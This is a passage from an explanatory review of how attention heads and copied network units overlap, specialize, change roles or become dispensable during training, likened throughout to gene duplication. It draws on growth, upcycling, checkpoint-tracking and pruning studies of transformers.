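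With weak regularization, the two heads can enter another state before they specialize, in which they have clearly different weights but identical overlaps with both features. They differ only in directions unrelated to the mark, where they fit accidental patterns in the training sequences. Comparing their weights would suggest that the heads have diverged, although neither has learned anything useful that the other has not. These differences can also delay specialization until there is more data.

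To see whether language models behave similarly, Catteau and colleagues trained small versions of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in masked words. Each model had four layers, with eight heads per layer. They trained five models on each training set, and the sets ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens from books and Wikipedia. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate text, then tested its heads on 1,000 newspaper sentences with known grammatical structure. For each word, they checked whether the other word with the strongest attention link to it was its grammatical parent, such as the verb that a subject belongs to.

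The score of the best head rose sharply over a narrow range of training-set sizes, along with abrupt changes in the loss. Models trained on little data began to overfit early and never developed a high-scoring head. Changing the learning rate shifted the training-set size at which the rise occurred, which complicates a purely statistical explanation, but the rise remained sharp.

This is good evidence that grammatical heads need a minimum amount of data, but weaker evidence that similar heads separate at that point, because the main score measures only the best head. A head could start tracking grammar without ever having resembled another. The experiment did not show a cascade, because the four most common grammatical relations emerged at about the same training-set size. A cascade did appear when the team trained a transformer on artificial sequences in which the next token depended on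 three groups of earlier positions. With more data, the model used more of the groups, starting with the most informative.

### Separation with and without a benefit

In the duplication-degeneration-complementation (DDC) model, two genes divide their work even though the organism gains nothing from it, whereas heads in the attention models separate because separation lowers the training error. If $C$ is zero or negative, the heads do not separate, however long training lasts. Heads that differ only because they fit noise still lower the error on the training sequences, but not on new ones.

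Another difference is that DDC divides an existing function, whereas the heads in the marked-token model keep their shared response to the constant feature and add opposite responses to the flipping feature. Among the gene models, escape from adaptive conflict is the closest match. It is imperfect because no single well-trained head preceded the pair, and the conflict appears only once the heads begin to learn the flipping feature.

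The timing also differs. Halving the mutation rate doubles the expected wait for a gene pair's first loss, but halving the initial difference between two heads adds only a fixed amount, $(\ln 2)/C$, to the time they take to separate. Krakauer and Nowak showed that the right asymmetry can preserve a redundant pair of genes, whereas in the attention models a small asymmetry ends the redundancy.

### Limits of one-layer models

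These results come from models that leave out most of a transformer. The marked-token model has no residual stream, no feedforward blocks and no trained value-output matrices. In a full model, these parts could filter out some of the noise from surplus heads, so those heads may do less harm than the theory implies. The input is also artificial, with random vectors in place of words and a few features of known strength.

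Chen, Sheen and colleagues' proof requires starting weights that are already lined up with the separate tasks. Language models are not initialized this way, and He and colleagues found shared heads without that assumption, so the outcome can change when it is dropped. Catteau and colleagues use a method from statistical physics whose main assumption has not been proved for this problem, although their simulations agree with its predictions in the cases they tested.

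All heads in a one-layer model are also interchangeable. Two heads in different layers receive different inputs and affect the loss by different routes, so they would get different gradients even with identical weights. The symmetry argument does not cover such heads, because they can become different without symmetry breaking. A one-layer model also cannot capture how a head in a later layer responds when an earlier one is removed.

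## Experiments that copy parts of a network and train the copies

Engineers sometimes enlarge a trained network by copying some of its parts and training it further, which can take less compute than training a bigger network from scratch. Copying gives two parts a known common ancestor, which heads in ordinary training lack, so these experiments are the closest match to gene duplication. Most of them copy feedforward units or blocks, however, so they provide only indirect evidence about attention heads.

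### Copying a unit without changing the output

A feedforward block consists of many hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the resulting activity by its outgoing weights. Suppose a unit has an activity of 3 on some input and an outgoing weight of 6, so that it contributes 18. To copy it, an engineer adds a second unit with the same input weights and gives each of the two an outgoing weight of 3. Both have an activity of 3, and together they contribute 9 + 9 = 18. The total is right for every other input too, because the two activities always match:

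$$v\,\sigma(w\cdot x) = \alpha v\,\sigma(w\cdot x) + (1-\alpha)\,v\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$$

Here $w$ stands for the input weights, $v$ for the original outgoing weight and $\alpha$ for the share of $v$ that one copy receives. Engineers call this kind of copying function-preserving growth. It also works for an attention head. Both copies keep the original $W_{QK}$, and the engineer multiplies $W_{OV}$ by $\alpha$ in one copy and by $1-\alpha$ in the other. The copies attend to the same positions, and their outputs add up to the original output.

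When two copies split the original's contribution evenly, deleting one removes half of it, unlike the loss of a newly duplicated gene. The pair resembles Hahn's example of two genes that each make half the enzyme an organism needs. Neither copy is free to change as Ohno imagined, although doubling one copy's contribution would make the other unnecessary.

### Copies that move in lockstep

In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) copied hidden units halfway through training. Their language model had 64 small feedforward blocks, called experts, in each layer and used eight of them for each token. After training on 100 billion tokens, the team doubled the hidden units in every expert from 512 to 1,024, then trained on another 100 billion. The number of attention heads stayed the same. The table gives the final loss for several ways of setting the new units' weights.

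| How the new units started | Final loss |
|---|---|
| No new units (the small model throughout) | 2.3673 |
| Even copies | 2.3276 |
| Even copies with small, opposite perturbations | 2.3256 |
| Copies with outgoing weights split 1:2 | 2.3180 |
| Random input weights, copied outgoing weights | 2.3177 |
| Zero input weights, copied outgoing weights | 2.3157 |
| Even copies that the optimizer treats differently | 2.3153 |
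| Large model trained from scratch | 2.3096 |

Identical copies left the network's output unchanged when they were added, but by the end of training they performed worse than units with random or zero input weights. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the copies changing in the same way as each other, which they call a "symmetry lock".

The lock also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, keeps a running average of each weight's past gradients and another of their squares. It sets each step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. The new gradient makes up a tenth of the first average. If the original's average was 1 and the original and the copy both receive a gradient of 0.5, the original's average becomes 0.95. A copy that inherited the average also moves to 0.95 and stays locked to the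 original, but a copy whose average started at zero moves to 0.05.

The team tried copying the averages to the new units, erasing them for all units, and erasing them for the new units only. The first two options treat the copies alike and gave clearly higher losses. Erasing only the new units' averages lowered the loss, and so did briefly raising the new units' learning rate to 1.3 times its current value. Muon, an optimizer designed to make the updates within a weight matrix less alike, did not make the copies diverge either, because its calculation also treats identical copies the same way.

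Two units that stay identical can compute only what one unit could, but the model with even copies still achieved about 70% of the improvement from training the large model from scratch. The copies may have drifted apart a little, or they may have trained faster as a pair. AdamW's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so two identical copies change their combined output weight about twice as fast as a single unit would.

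Copies did drift apart in an earlier study, *Scaling Smart* (Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which doubled the width of models from three open families by copying weights evenly. The similarity between copied weights started at 1 and fell during training in most of the layers examined, without any deliberate intervention. Samragh and colleagues suggest that dropout made the copies diverge. Copies with different weights can still perform the same function, but the copied matrices also came to use about as many independent directions as those of a model trained from random weights. The method can also enlarge attention layers, but the study measured similarity only in feedforward layers and the matrix that produces the final logits.

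A copied unit had little advantage over a blank one in these experiments. In Yu and colleagues' runs, units with zero input weights did almost as well as the best copies. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues found in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) that copying existing weights and padding with zeros performed about equally well on their own. Adding noise improved both methods, and also shrinking the inherited weights improved them further. Genes are different because a duplicate already encodes a working protein that evolution can modify, while random DNA rarely does. Gradient descent can build a useful unit from almost any starting weights that break the symmetry.

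In the *E. coli* experiment, most cells soon had a spare copy that no longer worked. Locked network copies persist because no random damage affects one and spares the other. Their overlap lasts without any selection for a backup, and the gene models do not include this explanation.

### Unequal shares and copied heads

Before these studies, *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) had proposed giving the copies unequal shares of the outgoing weights, $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ with $\alpha \neq 1/2$. Net2Net, the 2015 method that introduced function-preserving growth, used equal shares and separated the copies by adding noise, which slightly changed the output. Unequal shares preserve the output exactly and still give the copies different gradients.

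LEMON also copies whole attention heads. To go from two heads to three, for example, it duplicates the query, key and value weights of one head and divides that head's output weights unequally between the two copies. Training a model enlarged with LEMON took 56.7% less computation than training from scratch for an image-recognition transformer and 33.2% less for BERT. But Wang and colleagues enlarged the feedforward blocks and added heads and layers at the same time, and also changed the learning-rate schedule, so the savings aren't evidence of whether the copied heads came to do different jobs.

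AdamW may weaken the effect of unequal shares. If one copy's gradients are always $\alpha$ times as large as the original's, the average gradient $m$ and the average squared gradient $s$ change in a way that cancels:

$$\frac{\alpha m}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 s}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{s}}$$

The input weights of both copies then take the same steps, apart from a brief adjustment after copying and the effect of a tiny constant that AdamW adds to the denominator. Yu and colleagues still found that unequal shares helped in feedforward units. A 1:2 split reduced the loss from 2.3276 to 2.3180, but combining an uneven split with LEMON's faster learning-rate decay raised it to 2.3307 or more.

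LEMON can also add a whole layer without changing the output, for example by giving two copies opposite outgoing weights, $\alpha v$ and $-\alpha v$, so that their contributions cancel. Removing both copies then leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. In a backup pair, by contrast, either part can be removed without changing the output, but not both.

### Copying a block into several experts

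A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one feedforward block with several. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token, and only the $k$ highest-scoring experts process it. With $g_i$ for the weight the router gives to expert $E_i$, the output is

$$y = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the weights on the chosen experts' outputs add up to one. Upcycling builds such a layer from an ordinary trained model by copying its feedforward block into every expert. While the experts are identical, any choice of experts gives the original output, for example $0.7E + 0.3E = E$. Each expert is a complete copy, so removing one does no harm while others remain. This is closer to a fresh gene duplication than dividing a unit's outgoing weights is.

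In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of setting the experts' initial weights. They trained ordinary models on a trillion tokens of mostly English and Japanese text and computer code. They then converted the models to have eight experts per layer, with two active for each token, and trained them on 500 billion more tokens. The table gives average scores on 12 tests for two sizes of the original model.

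| How the model started | 152 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Plain copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise on half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with half the hidden units replaced by random ones | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| Entirely random experts, other parts inherited | 18.9 | 38.9 |

Experts that started as plain copies did worse than experts trained from scratch, provided the rest of the model came from the trained original. The best method, which gives the paper its name, replaced a different random half of the hidden units in each expert. The chance that all eight experts lose a given unit is $0.5^8$, or 0.4%, so nearly every original unit survives in at least one expert.

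This resembles the complementary damage in the duplication-degeneration-complementation (DDC) model, but here engineers inflict all the damage at once and replace the lost units with trainable random ones. The experts can therefore acquire new functions as well as divide the old ones among themselves, and the scores do not measure how much of each occurred.

Another option is to start with experts that have already diverged. Nakamura and colleagues used experts from models trained separately on Japanese, English and code. At the larger size, the resulting model scored 38.6, below the half-random copies, despite 300 billion extra tokens of training. *DivMoE* (2026) also builds experts from domain specialists, and notes that experts derived from a single source give the router no initial differences to use.

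Copies need enough data to become useful. In *SPRI*, Shan, Mao and colleagues (2026) upcycled a speech model to translate from English into 15 languages, using only about 6,900 hours of speech. The ordinary model, fine-tuned on the same data, scored 19.66 on a standard measure of translation quality. Models with plain copies scored 17.19, those with noisy copies 18.36 and those with half-random copies 18.85. Each converted layer also had a shared expert, an intact copy that processed every token. Plain copying therefore doubled the layer's output at the start, which is comparable to doubling the dose of a gene's product.

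Shan and colleagues' own method scored 22.24. It keeps the shared expert intact and starts the layer's eight other experts as very small corrections. The team divided the original output matrix into four parts and built two nearly identical experts from each. This is close to Ohno's scenario, because the shared expert preserves the old function while the others can change at little risk.

### The router as gene regulation

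An expert's feedforward weights are like a gene's coding region, since they determine what the expert does with a token. Its column of the router matrix is like a regulatory element, since it determines which tokens the expert receives. Either set of weights can change while the other stays the same.

Genes duplicated with the whole genome start with identical patterns of activity, but upcycling usually gives each expert a random router column, so even identical experts receive different tokens and different gradients from the first step. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, attribute the poor specialization of plain copies to a lack of initial gradient differences, but strictly, copies lack those differences only when they process the same tokens. The differences a random router creates need not follow any useful division of the text.

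The prediction loss also cannot improve the router at the start, because identical experts give the same output whichever ones the router chooses. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) makes this point with a model of two experts, then analyses whether the router amplifies a small difference between them. The calculation covers only the first departure from symmetry.

The router also makes experts compete. An expert that it never selects gets no gradient from the prediction loss, so it cannot improve while the others keep learning. In Nakamura and colleagues' larger model with plain copies, the router chose the same two of the eight experts and made little use of the other six, even though the training objective included a penalty for uneven use, calculated across the whole model. When the team applied the penalty to each layer separately, the router used the copies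 almost equally in every layer but the last. Over 40 billion tokens, training loss and test scores differed little between the two versions. The stricter penalty kept most copies from falling out of use, but they continued to overlap and were no more useful.

Half-random copies specialized under both penalties, as did experts trained from scratch. Some experts mainly received Japanese text, others English or code. This is evidence that their inputs differed, much as gene activity differs between tissues, so Birchler's warning about such differences applies. Nakamura and colleagues did not remove experts to test whether others could replace them. *Marco-MoE* reports a similar pattern in models covering 29 languages, with related languages sharing experts and isolated ones using more specialized sets. In its smaller model, each original feedforward block was cut into eight slices, and 29 partly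 random copies were made of each slice, giving 232 experts per block.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes an even closer parallel to gene loss. The model's developers expanded each layer of a language model from 20 experts to 460 by making 23 versions of each. When the versions were nearly identical, the router favoured one from each family and sent little or no input to the rest, so the layer's effective capacity shrank back towards the original 20 experts. The remedy was to choose experts probabilistically during early training, which gave the clones time to diverge. The evidence is weaker than for Drop-Upcycling, because some of it is recorded only in transcripts of work sessions and the clearest collapse occurred in an unreleased variant.

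A starved expert differs from a pseudogene, however, because its weights remain intact apart from weight decay, and it could return to use if the router changed. In some systems, engineers also keep copies active by setting the router's weights. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes splitting a block in two, duplicating both halves, and setting the router's starting weights so that they always send a token to one complete set. The router therefore activates the halves of a set together at first, somewhat like genes that switch on together.

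Ordinary attention heads have no router, so every head in a layer processes every token. A copied head therefore can't miss out on training by losing tokens to other heads, as a copied expert can to other experts. But two copied heads also always receive the same input, which makes them more likely than copied experts to change in lockstep.

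## Heads followed through training, checkpoint by checkpoint

Ordinary training never duplicates a head, so researchers compare checkpoints from a single run and measure what each head does at each one. In these comparisons, some heads settle into different functions and others change function partway through training.

### Sixteen heads in a small model

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed a model with about 3 million parameters through about 50,000 steps of training on ordinary text. The model had two layers of eight heads each and no feedforward blocks.

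They tracked how tightly the loss constrains each head's weights. Hold the rest of the model fixed, and take all the nearby settings of one head's weights that change the loss by less than a small amount $t$. If $V(t)$ is the volume of that region, the head's refined local learning coefficient is

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to 0}\,\log_2 \frac{V(t)}{V(t/2)}$$

Suppose the loss rises by $x^2 + y^2$ when two weights move by $x$ and $y$. The region where the loss rises by less than $t$ is a disc, and halving $t$ halves its area, so $\lambda$ is 1. If $y$ has no effect, the region is a strip, and halving $t$ narrows it only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. If neither weight matters, $\lambda$ is zero. The coefficient therefore measures complexity, roughly how much information the head's weights must hold for the head to work.

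Wang and colleagues estimated it by making many small random changes to a head's weights and averaging the rise in loss. The method assumes that the model has reached a minimum, which is unlikely at a checkpoint partway through training, so they trusted the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

The sixteen curves looked similar early in training and then separated. A standard clustering method, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. Two first-layer heads attend to the previous token and one attends to the current token. Two second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mary", an induction head attends to "Smith" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The other eleven heads mainly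 help predict common phrases. The team chose the number of groups by eye, but the groups mostly reappeared in three more runs with different random starting weights.

Two heads with similar curves are about equally complex, but they may never have done the same job. To identify the jobs, the team ablated each head and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, first at step 8,500 and again at the end of training.

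At step 8,500, a first-layer head, 0:0, helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head, 1:0, had taken over those phrases, while 0:0 still predicted "ago" as the ending of words such as "archipelago". In the finished model this looks like subfunctionalization, with each head doing part of an older job. The earlier checkpoint contradicts that reading, because 1:0 had no apparent part in predicting "ago" at step 8,500.

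Another first-layer head, 0:7, at first completed comparisons such as "more … than". It later helped to close brackets and quotation marks, and a second-layer head took over the comparisons. This is closer to neofunctionalization, since the first head gained a new function and lost an old one that another head continued. The evidence is limited, though, because a prediction can drop out of a head's top 1,000 when the head starts to matter more for other predictions, even if its contribution to the original one has not changed.

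The two induction heads ended with nearly identical coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Ablating that head mainly harmed performance on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. It formed several thousand steps after the other, so the pair did not start together on one job and then split it. A case for subfunctionalization would require evidence that the older head gave up code patterns once the newer one had formed.

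Because the coefficient holds the rest of the model fixed, a head whose function another head fully covers can score as low as a head that does nothing.

### Induction heads that change jobs

In the best-documented change of role, heads first copy repeated text and later carry information about a task. Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model can infer that it should produce opposites. Some heads, called function-vector heads, write a compact representation of the task into the residual stream. Researchers can add that representation to a different prompt to make the model perform the task without examples.

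Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes to the right token when a string of 50 random tokens repeats. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

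Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had started with induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell gradually as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head make the opposite change.

This case meets several of the requirements for neofunctionalization. The heads' behaviour overlapped early in training, and some of them then gained a function that none had shown before. The average induction score of the top 2% of induction heads levelled off or dipped only slightly, which suggests that other heads kept the old function. Those heads are still useful in the finished models. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating them reduced the benefit of a long context more than ablating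 function-vector heads did.

It is less certain that the heads that changed stopped performing induction. In most of the finished models, the top function-vector heads still had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, although most heads score so low that this rank may not mean much. A head's induction score could also fall because the head now performs both functions and divides its attention between them. Yin and Steinhardt consider this possibility but think it fits their ablations poorly, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does serious damage. Their preferred explanation, that induction heads are an early form of function-vector heads, doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

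The induction score also measures only where a head attends, not what it copies. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that shaped them, found that a measure based on attention alone was worse at identifying the examples that promote induction.

It is also unclear why the heads change. In Ohno's account, the dedicated induction heads would have freed the others to change by handling induction. Yin and Steinhardt instead suggest that induction is a stepping stone that makes the harder function easier to learn. If Ohno's account holds, disabling the dedicated heads during training should keep the others performing induction. The stepping-stone account predicts that preventing a head from ever learning induction should delay or block the new function. Yin and Steinhardt leave such experiments to future work.

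### Why one induction head is not enough

Several induction heads often form where one could perform the task. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigates why this happens in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, then one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could not memorize them.

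For a long time the model guessed between the two labels it had seen and was right half the time. Then accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. Head 3 emerged first and became the strongest, but all eight heads showed some induction behaviour.

Removing any single head other than Head 3 made almost no difference to accuracy. Removing Head 3 and leaving the other seven heads in its layer active lowered accuracy by about 1%, to about 98%. Accuracy was also 98% when Head 3 was the only active head in the layer. By the narrow definition used earlier, every head but Head 3 is redundant for accuracy.

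The heads are not quite redundant when measured by training loss. When Singh and colleagues switched them on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell each time. Accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the right label first, but the loss also falls as the model becomes more confident in that label, and gradient descent works to reduce the loss. The nearest genetic parallel is a duplicate gene that survives because the organism benefits from more of the same product.

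The extra heads also speed up learning. Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together. A head may therefore form because it helps during training, even if the finished model barely needs it. They used no dropout, so this overlap did not need repeated failures to persist. However, the overlap was between active heads, while the earlier prediction about dropout concerned backups.

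The heads also influence one another's development. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model but the third slowest when trained alone, perhaps because Head 3 sped it up. Singh and colleagues considered whether the heads divide the labour, with later heads forming to correct the first head's mistakes, and found mixed evidence. On its own, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. If the other heads had specialized in these sequences, they should have done unusually well on them, but Head 5, for example, scored 56% on them and 65% overall. These sequences seem to be harder for every head. However, when the team gave each head a perfect attention pattern, so that only copying errors remained, Head 3 made more errors on two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two.

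Larger models trained on real text also spread copying over many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with models that had an extra output component for copying tokens from the context. The ordinary models had 13–15 induction heads, while the modified ones had 4 but copied better. This suggests that heads learn to copy because copying lowers the loss, and that fewer do so when another component already copies. The number of induction heads also depends on chance. Two of the four runs by Wang and colleagues produced two, and the other two produced only one.

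### Roles that move while the method stays

Some heads stop performing a function long after they have learned it, with no visible effect on the model's performance. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints saved over 300 billion tokens of training. They looked for circuits, the small sets of connected components that account for most of a model's performance on a task.

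One task used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. After about 4 billion tokens, a fifth-layer head in the 160-million-parameter model began attending to the correct name and copying it, but it abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head in the same model specialized in continuing sequences, such as by raising the score of "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head six layers later gained it. Performance on the related tasks stayed steady.

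The method for choosing between Mary and John also stayed the same. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. A second group uses this to steer a third group away from "John", and the third group copies "Mary". Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step, at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed in this model and at about a third of those checkpoints in the larger ones. The figures were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, with no dramatic shifts when individual heads changed roles. The sets of components in the circuits also tended to be more stable in larger models.

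This resembles the drift in activity between duplicate genes that Birchler distinguishes from subfunctionalization. But the two sequence heads are six layers apart and have no common origin. When a gene is lost, its function usually survives only if a duplicate already performs it, whereas gradient descent can rebuild a lost head's function in a different head.

Model size may affect how readily heads compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* compared changes in induction scores in two Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter model, the scores moved by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened considerably while others strengthened.

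Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance stable, but they did not test this. Self-repair happens immediately, when removing a head changes the inputs to later heads whose weights stay fixed. Heads exchange roles between checkpoints through changes to their weights, so self-repair could protect performance during the exchange but does not explain why the exchange happens.

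### Whether overlap grows

Heads begin with unrelated random weights, so their overlap can grow during training, unlike that of duplicate genes. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this overlap in OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at checkpoints from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. A head's $W_{QK}$ combines the matrix that turns the vector at the current position into a query with the matrix that turns each earlier vector into a key. A third matrix produces the value, which is the information the head passes on.

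Each of these matrices reads a limited number of directions in the residual stream. The overlap among the heads of a layer is the sum of their separate counts minus the number of directions they read together. For example, if two heads read 128 directions each but only 246 together, they share

$$128 + 128 - 246 = 10$$

Near the start of training, the heads in a layer shared fewer than five directions for keys, queries or values. The overlap between keys then grew steadily, and faster than the overlap between queries. The values stayed almost completely separate throughout. Heads in the same layer thus came to use more of the same information to determine where to attend, but still read different information to pass on.

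Two heads that share keys can still attend to different tokens if their queries differ, so they are not necessarily interchangeable. The paper tested the overlap in a fully trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, by replacing half of the heads' keys with estimates calculated from other heads. This lowered the average score on a set of mathematics tests from 36.8% to 34.8%. Doing the same to the values lowered it to 32.5%. The paper suggests that keys may align because all heads in a layer receive the same input, but it does not establish the cause.

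*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) reports that a different kind of redundancy also increased as GPT-2 was trained from scratch. Its measure is how much a layer's attention output repeats information already present at the current position, and values near 1 mean that attention adds almost nothing new. The value rose from 0.52 after 10,000 steps to 0.72 after 300,000. Because the measure compares attention output with the residual stream it feeds into, the rise does not imply that the heads became more like one another.

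Much less is known about when backup behaviour appears. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) tracked the emergence of backup behaviour, induction heads and function vectors in toy models. The researchers silenced each head in turn at regular intervals during training and measured how the influence of later layers changed. The same procedure could show when backups appear in larger models with published checkpoints.

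### Selection and cause

How researchers choose which heads to follow can bias the record. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selected a head in a finished Pythia model with 160 million parameters and traced it backwards. The head gave 0.9% of its attention to its eventual target at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end. This is a clear history of one successful head, but the method cannot find heads that did the same job early and then lost it. Surveys of surviving gene duplicates have the same bias. Yin and Steinhardt concentrate on the top 2% of heads, so their results do not show how many early induction heads ended up with no job.

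Even a complete record leaves the cause of a change uncertain. When one sequence head faded in the Pythia model and another grew, the second may have been compensating for the first. Alternatively, the second may have started improving before the first declined, which would have weakened the gradient that maintained the first. Or a change in an earlier layer may have favoured one and harmed the other. To test the first explanation, one could freeze the first head's weights just before the exchange and continue training. If the second head still took up the role, the first head's decline could not have been the cause.

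Singh and colleagues ran similar experiments on their small model. They fixed the results of chosen computations throughout training, which they call clamping, and watched how the remaining parts developed. Their induction circuit has three parts. A first-layer head passes on information about the previous token, the induction head uses it to find the matching character, and the same head copies the label. All three must work, so the circuit's strength is roughly the product of the strengths of its parts, $abc$. If each part rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.001 to 0.125 to 0.73, which looks like a long delay followed by a sudden jump.

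When the team supplied a perfect match from the start, the model learned to copy labels smoothly and without delay, although a conventional measure of copying had shown an abrupt change across checkpoints of the unmodified run. Clamping also separated two causes of delay that looked alike in the full model. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching.

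## Pruning studies and idle heads

Pruning measures how many heads a trained model can do without. A removable head may be the equivalent of a pseudogene, but it may also duplicate another head's work or matter only for text missing from the test.

### The first pruning studies

Two groups pruned attention heads from translation models in the same month of 2019. These models have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which generates the translation. Self-attention heads in each part process that part's own text, and cross-attention heads carry information from the encoder to the decoder.

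In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested an English–French translation model with 288 heads, arranged in 6 layers of 16 for each of three kinds of attention. They set heads' outputs to zero without retraining and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed the score significantly when removed alone, and removing 4 of those 8 raised it.

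They then cut one layer at a time down to its single best head. This lowered the score only a little for most layers, but by 13.6 points for the last cross-attention layer. The same test on BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, never lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

To remove many heads at once, the team multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the intact model, and ranked heads by how strongly the loss reacts to it:

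$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

When the lowest-ranked heads were removed first, the translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance fell noticeably, but removing more made it drop sharply. This ranking examines heads one at a time in the intact model, so it cannot identify a dormant backup, which matters only once another head is gone.

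When heads were removed one at a time, 92% of the encoder heads looked dispensable, but only 20% of all heads could be removed together. The two figures cover different sets of heads, and cross-attention explains part of the gap. But pruning only encoder or only decoder self-attention down to 20% of its heads still lowered the score to around 30, so many of the heads that were dispensable individually could not all be removed together without hurting performance.

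Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller German–English model after each pass through its training data. After the first two passes, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score. The dispensable heads appeared during training, unlike duplicate genes, which are most redundant just after duplication.

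### Which heads survived

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let the training process choose which heads to keep. They started from a trained English–Russian model with 48 encoder heads, gave each head a gate that could open or close, and trained further on a modified loss:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(\text{gate } h \text{ is open})$$

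Every open gate adds a penalty to the loss, much as an extra gene uses some of a cell's energy, so a head stays only if it improves translation enough to outweigh that penalty. During pruning, the team let the encoder's weights change but froze the decoder so that it could not take over the encoder's functions.

On one standard translation dataset, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, 4 were enough to stay within 0.25.

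Before pruning, Voita and colleagues identified three kinds of specialized head. Positional heads attend to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than a guess based on distance would. The third kind is a single head in the first layer that attends to the rarest words in the sentence. The subtitles model still had all three kinds when 17 heads were left. Across the whole model, training closed encoder self-attention heads first, and cross-attention heads tended to last longest.

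Under heavier pruning, functions moved to the surviving heads, and some positional heads also began to track grammar. This is the reverse of subfunctionalization, since one head takes on functions that two had performed. Because the encoder was still learning, a surviving head could acquire a function it had never performed, whereas a backup head takes over without retraining. However, the evidence comes from attention alone, and a head that already tracked grammar weakly might just have crossed the threshold.

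The heads that pruning removed had been useful during training. A model with 144 heads scored 29.6, and it scored 29.06 after being pruned to 36. A model trained from random weights with the same arrangement of 36 heads scored 28.56. Singh and colleagues' small model also learned faster with more induction heads than it eventually needed.

The number of heads that can be pruned probably depends on how demanding the task is. In the marked-token model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, about one head per hidden feature had to stay. BERT could lose 60% of its heads when judging whether a film review was positive, but only 40% on the harder sentence-pair task. This is consistent with the marked-token result, although nobody counted the features in either task.

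### Pruning heads in groups

Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads compute their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Removing one head from a group saves little memory, because the other heads still use the shared keys and values.

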